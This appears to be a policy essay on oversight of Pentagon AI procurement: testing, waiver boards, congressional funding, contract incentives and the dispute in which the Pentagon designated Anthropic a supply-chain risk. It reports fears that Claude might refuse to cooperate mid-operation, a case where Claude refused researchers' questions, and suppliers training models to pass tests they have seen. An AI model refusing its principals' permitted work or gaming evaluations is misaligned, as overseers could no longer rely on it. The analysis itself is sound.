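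GAO found some of these practices in the Pentagon's rules for software and urgent purchases, but they were largely missing from the rules for the standard route and the middle tier pathway, which account for most spending on weapons. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The review doesn't cover Hegseth's November 2025 order to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements, because GAO had already sent the Pentagon its draft.

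The evidence favours GAO's explanation for large weapons, though it doesn't rule out that the test office causes some of the delay. Waiting for a test range or for an official in Washington to approve a plan delays a programme without revealing any faults. A useful study would count those weeks separately from the weeks engineers spend on repairs. If the waits proved long, one remedy would be more reviewers. The law still requires the office to approve test plans for major programmes, so with half the staff it may take longer over each one.

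The argument for early and repeated testing is even stronger for AI, because the software changes so often. But this testing requires more testers over the life of a system and suppliers who share what they know long before delivery.

### Responsible AI without a veto

The Pentagon also has rules specifically for AI. In May 2021, the deputy defence secretary signed a memo setting out six tenets for responsible AI, covering matters such as governance, requirements and the workforce. A 2022 strategy listed 64 planned actions to put them into practice. According to Military Times, GAO found in an audit published on 14 October 2026 that 29 of the 64 were still unfinished that April.

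The responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the others soon. Officials told GAO that their parent organisation was being restructured after its move to the under secretary for research and engineering. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they faced in that period. The council has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet.

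GAO recommended giving the office a charter and enough staff, and the Pentagon agreed to both. Six of the ten parts of the department that GAO surveyed said they could apply the tenets better if they shared resources and best practices. The changes would help programme managers who want advice more than they would affect those who don't, because the tenets rest on a memo and the office has no general power to stop a system that doesn't follow them.

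An unfinished action plan is also weak evidence that a particular system is unsafe, since a programme can test its model thoroughly without the office's help. Nor would completing every form show that a programme had been careful. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as AI that works in operations. If the Pentagon accepted that, it could put the tenets into the test plans programmes already have to write, where a failure to meet them would be harder to overlook.

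### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

The January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in law, including pre-fielding checks that are set only by policy.

| Check | Where the requirement comes from | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Pentagon policy, which applies the law of war | Officials can change the procedure but not the law |
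| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary, who must then report to Congress |
| Operational testing of major programmes | Statute | Congress |
| Most testing of smaller programmes and software | Pentagon policy | The department |
| Responsible-AI tenets | A memo of 2021 | The department |

Most of the checks that apply to AI are ones the department controls by itself. A programme manager who wants to skip an extra round of tests on a targeting model may need only the board's agreement. It is less clear whether the board could waive a senior review, because the directive gives that power to the deputy secretary, who outranks the board's members. If the board did waive one, section 1061 would presumably still require the department to tell Congress, but the section does not cover waivers of other test policies.

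A board of this kind can do a lot of good. If two offices each demand a three-month security review of the same software, one review is probably enough, and a manager with no authority over either office needs someone to say so. But a necessary test can look as obstructive as a duplicate form to someone with a deadline. The manager who asks for a waiver will explain how much time the requirement takes, and the meeting can go ahead without anyone whose job is to explain what it prevents.

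The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of what the board has waived, so outsiders can't tell whether it has mainly waived paperwork or tests. A short public record of each waiver and the reason for it would largely answer that question, with a classified version for Congress where necessary.

### Congress's power over money

Congress can refuse to pay for a system, pass laws about it, demand reports and question officials in public. Its strongest power is over money, but that power is poorly suited to judging whether a system is ready.

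The temporary funding law in force in the autumn of 2026 shows how blunt a check Congress's control of funding can be. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, explains that the law kept spending at the previous year's levels until 11 December and barred new programmes from starting. A new drone programme had to wait however well the drone had been tested, because the delay came from a dispute about the whole budget and not from any judgement Congress had made about the drone.

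Annual funding can be a much better check. If legislators fund a three-year drone programme at $1 billion a year and it does badly in tests during the first year, they can withhold the remaining $2 billion. If they hand over all $3 billion at the start, they have to pass a new law to get any of it back.

The administration asked for much of its drone money in a form closer to the lump sum. To expand drone production, it requested $53.6 billion through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. Senate appropriators preferred the annual process. Their bill would give the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group an additional $3 billion, as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports. House appropriators called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated".

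The appropriators objected out of concern for stable funding and their own committees' authority at least as much as for testing. Their approach would still give Congress regular chances to review results. By contrast, legislators can withhold little of the $152.4 billion in the 2025 reconciliation law, because the Pentagon had committed 97.5 per cent of it by the end of September 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig.

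### Congress's power to find out

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight, "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, legislators or their auditors look for trouble themselves, as GAO does. In a fire alarm, they wait for people who have been harmed to complain. Legislators tend to prefer fire alarms because they take less time and the voters they help are grateful.

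"Fire alarm" oversight, in which Congress waits for others to report problems, works badly for military AI. Foreign civilians have no member of Congress to complain to, soldiers may not know that software contributed to an accident, and many of those who do know can't speak because of secrecy. Congress therefore depends on offices inside the government to look for faults before anyone is hurt, and the operational test office is one of the main ones. When Hegseth cut its staff, he also reduced what Congress could learn.

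Legislators ask questions about AI adoption, but the Pentagon can answer late or vaguely. On 21 September 2026, the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote of a "growing concern" that agencies were putting rapid adoption of AI ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon. Congress sometimes backs its requests with a penalty. In the 2026 act, it withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until his department handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats.

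Congress also has limited control over the new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. National Law Review notes that the president can set up a combatant command under existing law and need only notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the command may need new legislation to get the broad buying powers Hegseth described.

### The defence bills for 2027

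The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would keep the existing senior reviews and add criteria for testing. It would also define what human judgement requires, which the directive has never clearly done. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

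If the bill passed in that form, the defence secretary could no longer abolish the senior reviews by rewriting the directive, and the Barrier Removal Board could not set them aside. The committee does not oppose the weapons themselves, and it urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology while accepting the Democrats' language into the Republican majority's text.

The bill would require the operational test office to make sure that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. This is sensible, but the requirement would come as the administration was asking to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Section 917 of the same bill would create a robotics command that could also run its own operational tests. Unless Congress also specifies whose findings take precedence, a programme could favour the more lenient tester.

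The House passed its own bill on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme to record, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The Senate committee wants a similar repository that includes near misses. Either would start to supply the missing failure rates if units report honestly. Units that expect to be punished for reporting incidents will report few of them, which will make their systems look safe.

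The House bill also includes a framework for connecting, approving and deploying AI models faster on the department's AI platforms, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

None of this was law in mid-November. The full Senate had not taken up its committee's bill, and staff from the two chambers were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass one before 3 January 2027, both bills expire, and Democrats, who won both chambers in the 3 November elections, would write the next bill. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, and his proposal supplied most of its language on autonomous weapons. The idea of putting the directive into law would therefore probably survive even if the current bill did not.

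## Can contracts make suppliers wait until a system works?

Senior reviews and operational tests come after the supplier has decided how much work to put into a system. The contract is agreed earlier, and it determines who pays for extra testing and what the supplier must show before the buyer pays. In principle, a buyer could write terms under which a supplier that knows its system is unready would rather finish it than hand it over.

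### Who pays if the system fails?

Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree the payment in advance and the supplier keeps whatever it doesn't spend. A staged contract splits the project into steps, such as design, prototype and production, and the buyer decides after each step whether to pay for the next.

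| Contract | Who pays for two more months of testing | Who loses money if the system fails | Main temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus | The buyer | The buyer | The supplier works slowly or spends too much |
| Fixed-price | The supplier | The supplier, if the buyer notices before paying | The supplier skips work that the buyer can't see |
| Staged | Depends on the terms of each stage | The buyer loses the stages it has paid for, and the supplier loses the later ones | Both sides continue a weak project to protect what they have put in |

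A fixed price shifts most or all of the financial risk to the supplier and requires fewer financial reports, according to *Pairing provision price and default remedy*, an economics article on procurement. Congress set a preference for fixed prices in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2017, and the executive order of April 2026 made them the federal default. But no price can transfer the risk that soldiers will die if a drone they rely on fails in battle.

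Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, explained why buyers often prefer cost-plus terms for complex projects, even though these terms give the supplier little reason to economise. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, set out a simple version of the model. Let *τ* be the probability that the original design covers everything that comes up, so that the two sides have to change the project with probability 1 − *τ*. A fixed price lowers the cost of production from *c₁* to *c₀*. But changing a fixed-price contract involves more haggling, so a project that needs changes is worth only *v₀* to the buyer, compared with *v₁* on cost-plus terms. For a given design, cost-plus is better when

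(1 − τ)(v₁ − v₀) > c₁ − c₀

Suppose a fixed-price contract saves 10 in production but makes a change cost the buyer 40 more. Cost-plus is then better if the chance of a change is above 25 per cent. The chance would probably be lower than that for an order of standard batteries, and it would be far higher for a targeting model that needs retraining every month. The buyer can make changes less likely by writing more detailed plans, but these cost more when the project is complex.

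Private buyers of building work in Northern California behaved roughly as the model predicts. Between 1995 and 2000 they negotiated 44 per cent of their non-residential projects and put only 18 per cent out to open competitive bidding. They were more likely to negotiate complicated projects, usually on cost-plus terms. Public buyers, whose rules favour bidding, used it for 97 per cent of their projects, and Bajari and colleagues infer that governments lose money on complex work. Changes can be expensive even on simple work. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates that the cost of changes in highway paving was between 7.5 and 14 per cent of the winning bid. For very large projects, Makovšek and Bridge, in *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs*, consider the effects of strong financial incentives unclear.

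None of these studies covers weapons or software, but their reasoning suggests that a fixed price for a whole AI system is often a mistake. An earlier version of the theory, Bajari and Tadelis's *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (1999), found that cost-plus terms also become more attractive as finishing quickly becomes more valuable. The Pentagon therefore has two reasons to use cost-plus terms for urgent AI projects, although the government-wide default favours fixed prices.

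Cost-plus terms remove the supplier's reason to skip testing, because the buyer pays for it. But they give the supplier little reason to test well, since it earns its fee whether its engineers search hard for rare errors or repeat easy trials. One compromise is to reimburse development and testing but make the production order depend on the results.

### From prototype to production

The Pentagon can make this kind of bargain through an other transaction agreement, which is exempt from most federal purchasing rules. To use one for a prototype, the Pentagon usually has to give a significant role to a company that is new to defence, or get the participants to pay at least a third of the cost. If it chose the participants competitively and they complete the prototype successfully, it can give them a production contract without another competition.

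The law doesn't require a prototype to pass an operational test to count as successful, so much depends on the terms of the agreement. Suppose a company develops software that guides drones through jamming. If the agreement counts three good flights on a range with no jamming as success, the company could win a production order with a system that fails in its first real battle. If the agreement requires ordinary soldiers to fly the drones against a team trying to jam them, the company has a strong reason to wait until the software works. The programme office often helps write the definition of success and then judges whether the supplier has met it, so an office with a deadline may prefer the easier test.

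In July 2025 the Pentagon used these agreements for its contracts with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The department did not promise to spend the full amount, so it can stop early if a model performs poorly. GAO says that such agreements can ease companies' concerns about intellectual property, special accounting systems and slow awards, but that they also risk reducing accountability and transparency.

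If the terms are too harsh, good suppliers may stay away. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. They considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, and preferred agreements that were flexible, negotiated and quick. Sellers can be expected to like flexible terms, so their preference doesn't show that such terms produce reliable systems. But a flexible contract can still include a demanding test, as long as the supplier can choose how to pass it.

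### How large a penalty?

Suppose a buyer will pay a supplier 100 when it accepts a system. The system is not ready, and the supplier could finish it for 20, which would leave it with 80. If the supplier offers the system unready, it passes the buyer's test with probability *q* and earns 100. Otherwise it earns nothing and pays a penalty *F*. The supplier waits only if

100q − F(1 − q) ≤ 80

| Chance that the unready system passes (q) | Smallest penalty that makes the supplier wait |
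|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.85 | 33 |
| 0.8 or less | None |

At *q* = 0.9 the buyer needs a penalty as large as the whole price. A start-up with eighteen months of cash could not pay it, and a larger company would demand a higher price to cover the risk. Officials might also hesitate to impose it on the only supplier they have. At *q* = 0.7 the buyer needs no penalty, because the risk of losing the sale is enough to make the supplier wait.

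These two cases may differ by only a few trials. Software that misidentifies 5 per cent of vehicles has a 90 per cent chance of getting through two independent trials without an error and a 70 per cent chance of getting through seven. Five extra trials can therefore replace a penalty that few suppliers could pay.

A test can also deter a supplier from delivering an unready system without being long enough to prove that the system is safe. If a fault appears once in 1,000 uses, the buyer needs 2,995 clean trials to rule out a fault that common with 95 per cent confidence, but the unready system has less than an 80 per cent chance of passing even 224 trials. A supplier that knows about the fault and can fix it for 20 will do so. The shorter test doesn't help with faults that the supplier doesn't know about.

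The calculation assumes that a finished system always passes. If it passes with probability *r*, the supplier waits when

(100 + F)(r − q) ≥ 20

so the test has to distinguish finished systems from unfinished ones. A test that passes 90 per cent of finished systems and 75 per cent of unready ones gives the supplier too little reason to wait unless there is also a penalty of at least 33. Making the test harder for every system, perhaps with faulty range equipment, would not help.

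Allowing a supplier to resubmit a system can also weaken its incentive to wait. At *q* = 0.7, a supplier that can submit the same unready system twice has a 91 per cent chance of passing at least once, so it will expect to earn 91 by doing so and only 80 by finishing the work. The buyer can prevent this by requiring evidence of what has changed before it allows another attempt, and by using new trials.

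### Holding back payment

In the example, the supplier gets nothing until the system passes. Real buyers often pay in instalments, which leaves the supplier with less to lose. If the buyer has already paid 60 of the 100 before the test, only 40 depends on the result. At *q* = 0.7, the buyer then needs a penalty of about 27 to make the supplier wait, but needed none when the full payment was at risk.

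The simplest remedy is probably to withhold a large share of the payment until the system passes an operational test. The buyer still has the money, so it doesn't have to sue or collect from a company that may be bankrupt. The law doesn't require operational testing for most military AI, but a buyer can write a test with ordinary users into any contract.

Withholding payment until a system works is hard on small companies, which may need the money to pay the engineers who would finish it. A buyer can help by paying for development as it happens and holding back only the profit, or by arranging the test promptly. A supplier that has to wait nine months for a place on a test range loses money because of the government's delay.

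Suppliers do respond to terms like these. The economists Lewis and Bajari studied Minnesota highway contracts using daily records of planned and actual work. They found evidence that contractors adjusted their effort to the contract's deadlines and penalties, and estimated that better incentives would bring large benefits once traffic delays were counted. The study is about speed, which is easy to measure, and a similar contract for AI would need a measure of reliability that is nearly as easy to check.

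### Warranties

A warranty makes the supplier pay for faults that appear after delivery. Suppose *q* is 0.9, there is no other penalty, and the fault in an unready system that passes has a 50 per cent chance of appearing during the warranty period. A repair bill of about 22 would be enough to make the supplier finish the work before delivery. If the fault has only a 10 per cent chance of appearing, the bill would have to be about 111.

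Warranties therefore suit equipment that the forces use every day, such as the fighter engines for which the Air Force got better warranties in the 1980s. A warranty could also be useful for a drone that carries supplies between bases, but probably not for a model that selects targets only in wartime, because the warranty might expire before anyone saw the model fail.

The two sides also have to agree on what counts as a fault. If a vehicle-recognition model starts to fail after the enemy changes its camouflage, the supplier will say it delivered what it promised. A warranty could guarantee a stated error rate in stated conditions and require the system to log the conditions in which it operates.

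The warranty must also cover new versions of the software. In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues that supply contracts should oblige manufacturers to accept repeated legal reviews and make the changes the reviews require. She also wants buyers to give extra credit in tenders for qualities such as robustness. She warns that if buyers judge offers mainly on cost, schedule and technical performance, companies that invest in careful development may lose to those that don't.

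### Keeping a rival in the competition

A buyer can pay two or three companies to build competing systems and order only the one that tests best. A company that offers an unready system then risks losing the production order to a rival, which deters it as a large penalty would, without the buyer having to collect one.

Parallel development also provides some insurance. If each prototype costs 10 and has an independent 60 per cent chance of working, the buyer has a 60 per cent chance of getting at least one good system from one company, 84 per cent from two and 94 per cent from three. The second company adds 24 percentage points and the third only about 10. Two suppliers that build on the same language model may also share its faults, in which case the second adds less.

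Competition encourages companies to rush if the order goes to whichever finishes first. The buyer can avoid this by testing all the systems on the same date, late enough for a careful company to be ready, and choosing based on the results.

Project Maven has used a version of this remedy. Its officials told GAO that they gave relatively small contracts to several AI suppliers and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. Testing rival software this way may be much cheaper than building two rival fighter aircraft.

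### Rights to data and access to models

A buyer can test a system better if it has the supplier's training data and test records, and it can replace the supplier more easily if it owns the data a successor would need. These access and ownership rights strengthen the other remedies. The best time to get them is before the buyer awards the contract, while several companies are still competing for it.

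Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed found data and intellectual property rights difficult. Maven's managers held a two-day meeting on these rights with lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers, and still wanted more training. Some officials with experience of established AI programmes thought the government should prioritise owning data over owning algorithms. That seems sensible for a targeting system, since a new supplier can train a different model on the same labelled images.

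The government's rights to a system depend partly on who paid to develop it. A laboratory that spent billions of its own money on a language model is unlikely to give up ownership for a contract worth at most $200 million. But the government can ask for access instead. It could require the right to run its own tests on every new version before users get it, and to see all the supplier's test results, including the bad ones.

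The buyer should also keep some of its own data secret from the supplier. Guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget advises federal agencies to test AI on data that the supplier cannot see and that resembles the data in actual use. A supplier that has seen the test data can train its model to pass without making it better in the field. The guidance exempts national security systems, but a weapons programme could easily adopt the same rule.

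Access is cheaper than most of the alternatives and useful even when nobody suspects the supplier of hiding anything. But it requires staff who can interpret what they receive, and officials at all five agencies reported a shortage of technical experts.

### Liability for false test claims

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe up to three times what the government lost, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees can sue over the fraud on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which gives engineers a reason to report managers who falsify results.

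The government has to show that the false statement was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. A contract can make this easier. National Law Review's *New FAR Council Guidance* (2026) describes a new clause on diversity programmes that declares compliance material to payment and so exposes contractors to liability under the Act. A similar clause could cover test reports.

Even so, the Act would be easier to apply to false statements than to selective disclosure. A supplier that runs three demonstrations and shows only the best has not necessarily made a false statement. If the contract required a signed list of every trial, including failures, hiding the other two would be much riskier for the supplier. Optimistic forecasts of performance would still usually be legal, and a supplier that never looked for faults would have little to report.

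### What Boyle lets suppliers avoid

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that state law cannot make a military supplier pay for a design defect if three conditions hold:

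1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that the government should decide how to balance a weapon's safety against its combat effectiveness. If juries could second-guess that decision, suppliers would refuse some contracts or raise their prices. This is a good argument, since an informed principal sometimes wants an imperfect weapon quickly.

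The third condition encourages suppliers to share hidden information, because they could lose the defence if they keep quiet about a known danger. But it does much less to address hidden effort, because suppliers have to warn the government only about dangers they know of. A company that doesn't look for rare errors therefore has fewer warnings to give.

It is unclear how the defence would apply to learned software. The government can approve the shape of a hatch, but for a targeting model it might approve only a required accuracy, without knowing how the model reaches its answers. A court could decide that an accuracy figure is not a reasonably precise specification, which would leave the supplier more exposed to liability. It could instead decide that officials who tested a model and accepted its known error rate made the kind of choice that *Boyle* protects.

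Other rules limit lawsuits further. Soldiers generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected to their service, so a claim against the supplier may be the only one open to them. Foreign civilians have even less chance of winning. After the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, relatives of some victims sued the government and companies involved in making the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims, partly because American law bars suits over combat activities in wartime. A supplier deciding whether to delay a targeting system therefore has little reason to fear lawsuits over people the system might kill by mistake.

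### Tying shareholders' money to performance

On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14372, which tries to influence suppliers through their owners and executives. The order, the White House's *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026), says that large underperforming contractors may not pay dividends or buy back shares until they can produce "a superior product, on time and on budget". The defence secretary identifies these companies and notifies each one. The company then has 15 days to resolve the problem or, where the law allows, submit a plan approved by its board.

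The order mentions quality in its statement of purpose, but its detailed provisions are mostly about speed and volume. The secretary is to look for companies that are underperforming, investing too little, giving government work too low a priority or producing too slowly. Future contracts must link executives' bonuses to on-time delivery, increased production and the investments needed to expand stockpiles quickly. The bonus measures do not include test results or reliability in the field.

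A bonus of this kind can change the supplier's decision in the worked example. Suppose on-time acceptance brings an extra 10. If there is no penalty, offering the unready system is now worth 110*q*, while waiting is still worth 80. A supplier with a 75 per cent chance of passing would have waited without the bonus, but will now offer the system because 82.5 is more than 80. The several-tasks model predicts the same shift towards speed.

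The secretary could correct much of this without a new order. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the existing order leaves its key terms undefined and sets no metrics. The secretary could therefore treat a failed operational test as underperformance and pay delivery bonuses only after a system passes. But Mondaq's legal analysis *Defense Contractors Face Ban On Stock Buybacks And Dividends* discusses the order alongside the November 2025 strategy, whose mandate to accept more risk makes that interpretation less likely.

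Contractors might challenge the order's payout restrictions on existing contracts because neither those contracts nor current regulations authorise such limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order on Defense Contracting* (2026). The government probably has more freedom with new contracts. A ban on dividends would make little difference to a start-up that has never paid any, although the rules on executive pay could still affect it.

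In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put a version of the policy into its defence bill. *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors would have to submit plans for expanding production capacity, and that those that fell short could face limits on payments to shareholders. Industry groups replied that the restrictions would discourage investment and new entrants. Rewarding production capacity may be right when artillery shells are in short supply, but the difficulty with a targeting model is making it reliable, since copies are easy to make.

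### Buying AI without learning from it

To write better contracts, buyers need to find out which terms worked. In its April 2026 audit, GAO examined 13 AI purchases by the Pentagon and three civilian agencies, involving 44 contracts and agreements. None of the four systematically collected lessons from their purchases, because their policies did not require it. Officials said they had each had to work out for themselves how to buy AI.

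Other programmes could avoid a mistake the Pentagon made with Maven. It first funded the project without well-defined requirements in order to get new capabilities as fast as possible. Officials then found that they could not hold suppliers to account for their weekly deliveries, because the contracts did not specify clearly enough what suppliers had to provide. They have since been adding model performance requirements to follow-on contracts.

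The Army had a different problem with targeting software for its XM30 fighting vehicle. Proposals included licence fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. The Army refused and is looking for cheaper terms. A buyer that discovered such a fee only after building the software into its vehicles would have much less bargaining power and would find it harder to reject a poor update.

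The civilian cases are also relevant to armed forces. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to get a planning tool quickly, but then could not require the supplier to test it after the award. Another of its tools assessed storm damage from aerial images. Officials told the supplier that the model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, but they did not document the problem. They also expected errors in regions that the training images did not cover. An Army unit that buys image-recognition software could easily have the same problem and no record to consult.

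GAO chose its 13 cases for variety, so we can't tell from them how common each problem is. Only four were military, and GAO did not measure whether stricter terms led to more reliable systems. All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons, including contract clauses that worked, and to share them in a common repository. The repository will be more useful for weapons if it also records what happened after delivery, because a clause that got a system delivered on time may not have made it work well.

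## What happens when a supplier says its AI is not ready?

Contracts can reward a supplier for admitting its system's faults, but the buyer also has to want to hear about them. In the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic told the Pentagon that its model Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and refused to allow that use. This reversed the usual agency problem, in which a supplier keeps quiet about a system's limits because it wants to sell. By early March 2026, the Pentagon had moved to exclude the company from its supply chain.

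### The contract and the two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. DW reported that Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use before the dispute.

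Claude Gov came with a usage policy that allowed more than the civilian one, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not alter a deployed model or shut it down. The Pentagon could therefore have broken the terms without Anthropic noticing.

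In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and in the January 2026 AI strategy Hegseth ordered similar wording for every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different kind of reason for each. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted. He argued against surveillance mainly on the grounds of democratic values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web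 browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. In emails to the Pentagon, he also raised the practical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Testers could check the claim about weapons, but the claim about surveillance is mostly a view about what the law should allow, and an AI company has no special expertise in that. The two kinds of reason also overlapped, because Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". An official could reasonably wonder whether the company would still have found Claude unreliable for weapons if it had favoured such weapons. Amodei's statement gives no failure rate that might have settled the question.

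### The ultimatum and the designation

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to the summary judgment order, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

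Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. This designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, even as a subcontractor. No administration had applied it to an American company before.

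Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company had become hostile in the press and might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model and argued instead that it might supply a sabotaged new version. The day after the designation, Michael sent Anthropic draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

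### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation by "any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
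| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction in force | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no basis for thinking that a company that had openly argued about contract terms would turn to sabotage. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, but it could not impose much wider penalties on the company for criticising it.

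The appeals court in Washington applied a broader law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The majority did not think Anthropic's intentions mattered. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malice.

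Lin's account makes the evidence for that fear look weaker. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in what may be the same operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

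On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under the broader law. Pentagon contractors have to remove the company's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

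### Claude's use during the dispute

Under Hegseth's own announcement, Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's critical account of the appeal ruling, confirms that the government kept using Claude Gov after the designation. The court's majority thought this work was limited and did not undermine the Pentagon's case.

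*D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces an April order in which the same court wrote that the Pentagon had used Claude in connection with various military operations since 2024. The strikes on Iran began the day after the ban, and according to press reports, Claude was part of the Maven targeting system during them. These sources show that the Pentagon kept using Claude after the ban, but not what Claude did in any particular operation.

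### OpenAI's deal and seven more suppliers

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In an internal memo that the press later obtained, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his company's place, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well the layer works.

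A safety layer is usually software that checks a model's inputs and outputs and can block some of them, so it can restrict the user more than Anthropic's written limits did. If OpenAI controls the layer, it may be able to block the military in the middle of an operation, which is what Michael said he feared from Anthropic. If the Pentagon can switch it off, the layer protects against accidental misuse but not against an official determined to go ahead.

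By May 2026 the Pentagon had raised the number of companies whose frontier models could run on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. The extra competition was useful even apart from the dispute. But Kane and Chaudhry found no matching increase in evaluation, so the Pentagon depends more on what the suppliers choose to tell it.

### Who should decide?

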